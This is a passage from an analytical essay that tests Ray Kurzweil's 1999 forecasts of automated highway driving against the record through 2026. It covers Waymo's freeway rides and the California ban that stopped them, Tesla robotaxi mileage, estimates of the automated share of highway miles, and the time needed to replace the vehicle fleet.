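The choice between these rules could change the mark for "highly reliable" or "very few transportation accidents". The rest of the 2019 passage fails under any of them, because Kurzweil wrote "nearly all roads" and said that people would not be allowed to drive on highways. A grader could mark it correct only by replacing those words, as the popular paraphrase does, and even the most lenient version of that paraphrase is false given the mileage.

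The other common allowance is extra time. Armstrong gave the 2009 predictions until the end of 2011 because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format. Kurzweil similarly argued that, since he had specified his predictions by decade, one that was likely to come true within a year or two was "essentially correct". Extra time helped his prediction about phone apps that translate speech, which were only just appearing at the end of 2009, but not the one about intelligent roads, which were no more in use at the end of 2011 than two years earlier.

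Allowing two more years would not make the 2019 forecast correct either, because people could still legally drive on American highways at the end of 2021. Only a much longer allowance could change the verdict, and that would be generous by the book's own standards. In the book, only ten years separate the point when drivers may take their hands off the wheel from the point when the law bans them from driving on highways.

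## Whether the forecast was wrong or only early

A common defence of Kurzweil is that he gets the direction right and the date wrong. A reader discussing Armstrong's 2020 results proposed two testable versions of this. In the first, events come ten years late, so the 2019 chapter should be graded in 2029. In the second, everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil said, so the chapter, written in 1999, should come true in 2039. The reader gave the first about a 15 percent chance and the second about 25 percent. Armstrong doubted that one rule would fit all the predictions. He also noted that most of them stay true once they become true, so Kurzweil's score should rise over time anyway.

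For driving, the argument that Kurzweil was only early has already failed one test, whether it allows him ten extra years or twice the time he predicted. In 1999 he forecast that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, so either allowance moves the date to 2019. But in 2019 no American highway had the equipment, and nobody could buy a car that let them sit back and relax on one.

### Highway automation at the end of 2026

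In November 2025, Waymo began offering the public driverless highway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*). It later added Miami and Austin.

The service has stopped twice since then. Waymo paused it in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company updated the software to handle road closures better, and at the end of July Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars were about to return.

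The update did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them on November 11. Waymo then suspended highway rides in all five markets without saying for how long, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

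Tesla's driverless operation is newer and much smaller. The company began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. In July it reported 380,000 miles without them (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), and in early September it reported 1 million (Dow 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may include supervised driving.

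Tesla's customers still have to watch the road. The company now plans to allow unsupervised driving in the second quarter of 2027, but only in customers' cars that join its robotaxi fleet and stay within that fleet's service areas (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

Driverless trucks and Level 3 cars had also reached public highways by the end of 2025. Aurora, an American self-driving truck company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, though it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Mercedes-Benz launched a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022, and Nevada and California approved it in 2023. The American version worked only on certain highways, in traffic moving at up to 40 miles per hour. In December 2025, China approved its first two Level 3 models, one for designated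 roads in Beijing at up to 80 kilometres per hour and the other for designated roads in Chongqing at up to 50.

### The automated share in 2026

Waymo accounts for most of the driverless miles in the United States. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and 271.3 million by June 2026, according to Waymo. Waymo's city figures through March 2026 add up to about 220.6 million, which leaves roughly 50 million for the second quarter. That rate would produce about 200 million miles a year, and an estimate of 250 million allows for growth during the year.

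These totals cover all roads. A generous estimate counts every mile as a highway mile, as the estimate for 2019 did. It can also include 10 million miles for Tesla and 100 million for trucks, which is what 500 trucks would cover at 200,000 miles a year each. Rounding up to 500 million leaves 140 million for Level 3 cars and everyone else. Total American traffic has changed little since 2019, so the same denominator will do:

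*A*/*V* = 500 million / 1,130,994 million ≈ 0.044 percent.

The true figure is probably far lower, because Waymo's highway service was closed for more than two months in the summer and again from November 11, and its trips are short. Rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If a fifth of Waymo's miles were on highways, which is only a guess, it drove 50 million highway miles, or 0.0044 percent.

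The majority reading needs about 565 billion miles. The table shows how fast each estimate would have to grow to get there.

| Automated highway miles in 2026 | Share | Yearly growth to reach half in 2029 | Yearly growth to reach half in 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million (generous) | 0.044% | 10.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 50 million (a fifth of Waymo's miles) | 0.0044% | 22 times | 2.1 times |

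None of the recent figures comes close to the pace needed for 2029. Waymo's mileage in California nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its cars carried no passengers for almost half of those miles. Rides grew by about 53 percent. Waymo reportedly wants to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would be about a fourfold increase per year. At the present rate of roughly 50,000 miles per car per year, 20,000 cars would drive a billion miles a year. Even if all those miles were on highways, they would make up less than a tenth of one percent of highway travel.

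The 2039 date is harder to dismiss, because Waymo's present growth would be about enough to meet it if sustained for thirteen years. That growth may slow, because doubling a fleet of 4,000 is much easier than doubling one of 4 million, and the company would also have to find riders outside the large cities where it now operates.

The forecast comes closer to being true if supervised driving counts as automated, but it still fails. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, cites company reports in which 42 percent of the miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system are off highways, which leaves 58 percent on them. At that share, Tesla owners alone would have to drive about 970 billion supervised miles a year to account for half of all highway miles. If each car drove 32 miles a day, that would take more than 80 million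 Teslas, and the company has sold roughly 10 million worldwide.

Other brands now sell many cars with driver assistance, so an upper estimate like the one for 2019 is useful here too. Americans bought about 160 million new vehicles in the past ten years. If all of them had driver assistance and their owners each used it for 7.91 highway miles a day, the total would be about 460 billion miles a year, or 41 percent of highway driving. Heavier use could raise that estimate above half, but many of those vehicles have no driver assistance.

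### How long it takes to replace the cars

The surest reason that Kurzweil's date was too early is that cars last a long time. Suppose that every new car has automated driving from a certain day, that *N* new cars are sold each year and that *F* are registered. If no equipped car is scrapped, the equipped share after *t* years is *tN*/*F*, which reaches half when

*t* = *F*/(2*N*) = 276 million / (2 × 17 million) ≈ 8.1 years.

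For half the fleet to have the system by the end of 2019, carmakers would have had to fit it to every new vehicle from late 2011. Annual sales were below 17 million early in that decade, which makes the required starting date slightly earlier, but people drive newer cars more than old ones, which makes it later again. Nobody was selling even a Level 3 car in late 2011.

Owners must also use the system. If they use it for a share *u* of their highway miles, the time needed rises to *F*/(2*uN*). At 80 percent use that is about ten years, so every new car would have needed the system from late 2009. Below 50 percent use, automated driving never accounts for a majority of highway miles, even if every car has the system. By the earlier estimate, Tesla owners in 2018 used Autopilot for at most about 42 percent of their highway miles, though people might use a system more if they didn't have to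 supervise it.

A start in 2009 matches Kurzweil's own timetable, since he expected drivers to be sitting back on intelligent roads that year. But using that date means assuming that the system went from first use to every new car at once. Safety equipment rarely spreads that fast. Congress passed a law on rear-view cameras in 2008, but they became compulsory on all new American cars only in 2018.

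The predicted ban on human drivers makes the 2019 date even harder to defend. If every new vehicle had been fitted with automated driving for ten years, about 170 million of the 276 million vehicles would have had it. Banning human driving on highways in 2019 would still have kept the other 106 million off them.

The same calculation rules out 2029 for privately owned cars, because every new car would have had to be fitted with the technology from late 2021. For 2039, this would have to start in late 2031. Automation could spread faster in two ways. A robotaxi covers about four times as many miles as an ordinary car, so some 11 million of them could in principle supply half of highway travel. A software update could also automate cars that people already own, if their cameras and computers prove good enough. Tesla is relying on this, but Teslas are a small part of the American fleet.

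### What else the forecast missed

Kurzweil expected road agencies to build the equipment, but the federal programme lost its funding and the industry did without magnets. No one knows whether equipped highways would have worked if governments had paid for them. A car that followed magnets would have driven into a lane closed for construction, but a traffic centre that told every car about the closure could have prevented the construction-zone mistakes that led Waymo to take its cars off the highway.

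Those incidents are also the best evidence that rare situations at high speed held the technology back. Highways are usually simpler than city streets, but a car at 65 miles per hour has about twice the energy of one at 45 and needs about twice the distance to brake to a stop. A car that can't handle a situation on a city street can often stop and wait for help, but stopping in a highway traffic lane is dangerous.

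Waymo's cars still need help. The company's remote staff assisted them 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides, by Hubbard's count. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, therefore calls the cars "highly automated" rather than autonomous.

None of this shows that the cars drive worse than people. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But Waymo's record covers all roads, and most of the miles were driven before the public highway service began or on streets that aren't part of it, so the record is much stronger evidence about cities than about highways. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so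 older miles may be weak evidence about the present system.

It is less clear how much the law delayed automated driving before 2019. Florida already allowed driverless vehicles by then, and Starsky had run a truck there with an empty cab. Waymo could have tried highways in a permissive state, but it didn't test its passenger cars on them with nobody at the wheel until 2024. This suggests that the technology was the main obstacle. Fear of lawsuits may also have made companies more cautious, especially with Level 3 systems, where a crash can be the manufacturer's fault. But it is hard to separate that fear from doubts about safety.

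Regulation held back automated highway driving in 2026. California's order took Waymo's driverless cars off the state's highways, and the company responded by suspending its highway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. Kurzweil had instead expected the law to bar human drivers from highways.

### A different route to automated driving

Kurzweil expected driving to be automated on highways first, but Waymo took nearly the opposite approach. It put the sensors and computers in the car, opened its driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020, and didn't offer highway trips to the public until 2025.

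Kurzweil's order fits other products better. Autopilot, Super Cruise, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system and Aurora's trucks all began on highways. But it isn't clear that this path leads to driverless cars. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo has called the idea of gradually turning driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so, but Tesla's repeated delays are consistent with the claim.

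On the majority reading, Kurzweil should get credit even if highway driving is automated by a different route than he predicted, because the location of the sensors doesn't matter to a passenger who can sleep through the trip. If automated driving passes half of highway miles in 2039, it would be fair to say that he was right about the direction of change but twenty years early.

Kurzweil's full forecast is harder to defend as early rather than wrong, because it included guidance equipment in nearly all roads. Nobody is preparing to install that equipment, and the success of cars that don't need it makes installation less likely every year. The predicted ban on human drivers could still come, but no state is close to one. The defence works best for the claims about reliability, backup and accidents, which don't depend on where the equipment is.

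A Waymo highway trip, at normal highway speed and without the sensors in the road, is the closest thing so far to his 2009 scene. Waymo opened these trips to the public about sixteen years after his date. If his forecast for 2019 were equally late, it would come true in about 2035. If the delay instead grew in proportion to the length of the forecast, the date would be around 2050. One late prediction is a poor basis for dating another, but this one gives no support to 2029.

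Kurzweil later became more careful about dates. He joined Google in 2012, and in April 2015 he spoke about self-driving cars at the annual conference of the Society of Automotive Engineers, which created the SAE scale. *Self-driving cars hold key to future highway* (Szczesny, 2015) quotes him as saying, "The technology works. It's not far away." But he would not say when such cars would be common, explaining that Google had advised him to say it didn't know. He did not repeat or replace his 2019 date, which was then less than five years away.

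His reasons had changed too. In 1999 he relied on roadside sensors and the consortium's schedule, but by 2015 he was relying on cheaper computing and better AI, and expected people to share self-driving cars through services like Uber. The 2015 forecast is much closer to what Waymo went on to build. He also said that the cars must be "much more reliable than the technology they replace" before Google would release them, and the date they would meet that condition can't be predicted from faster computers alone.

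In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil opens the chapter on jobs with self-driving cars. He traces their development from DARPA's 2005 desert race to Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix. These systems put the intelligence in the car rather than in the road.
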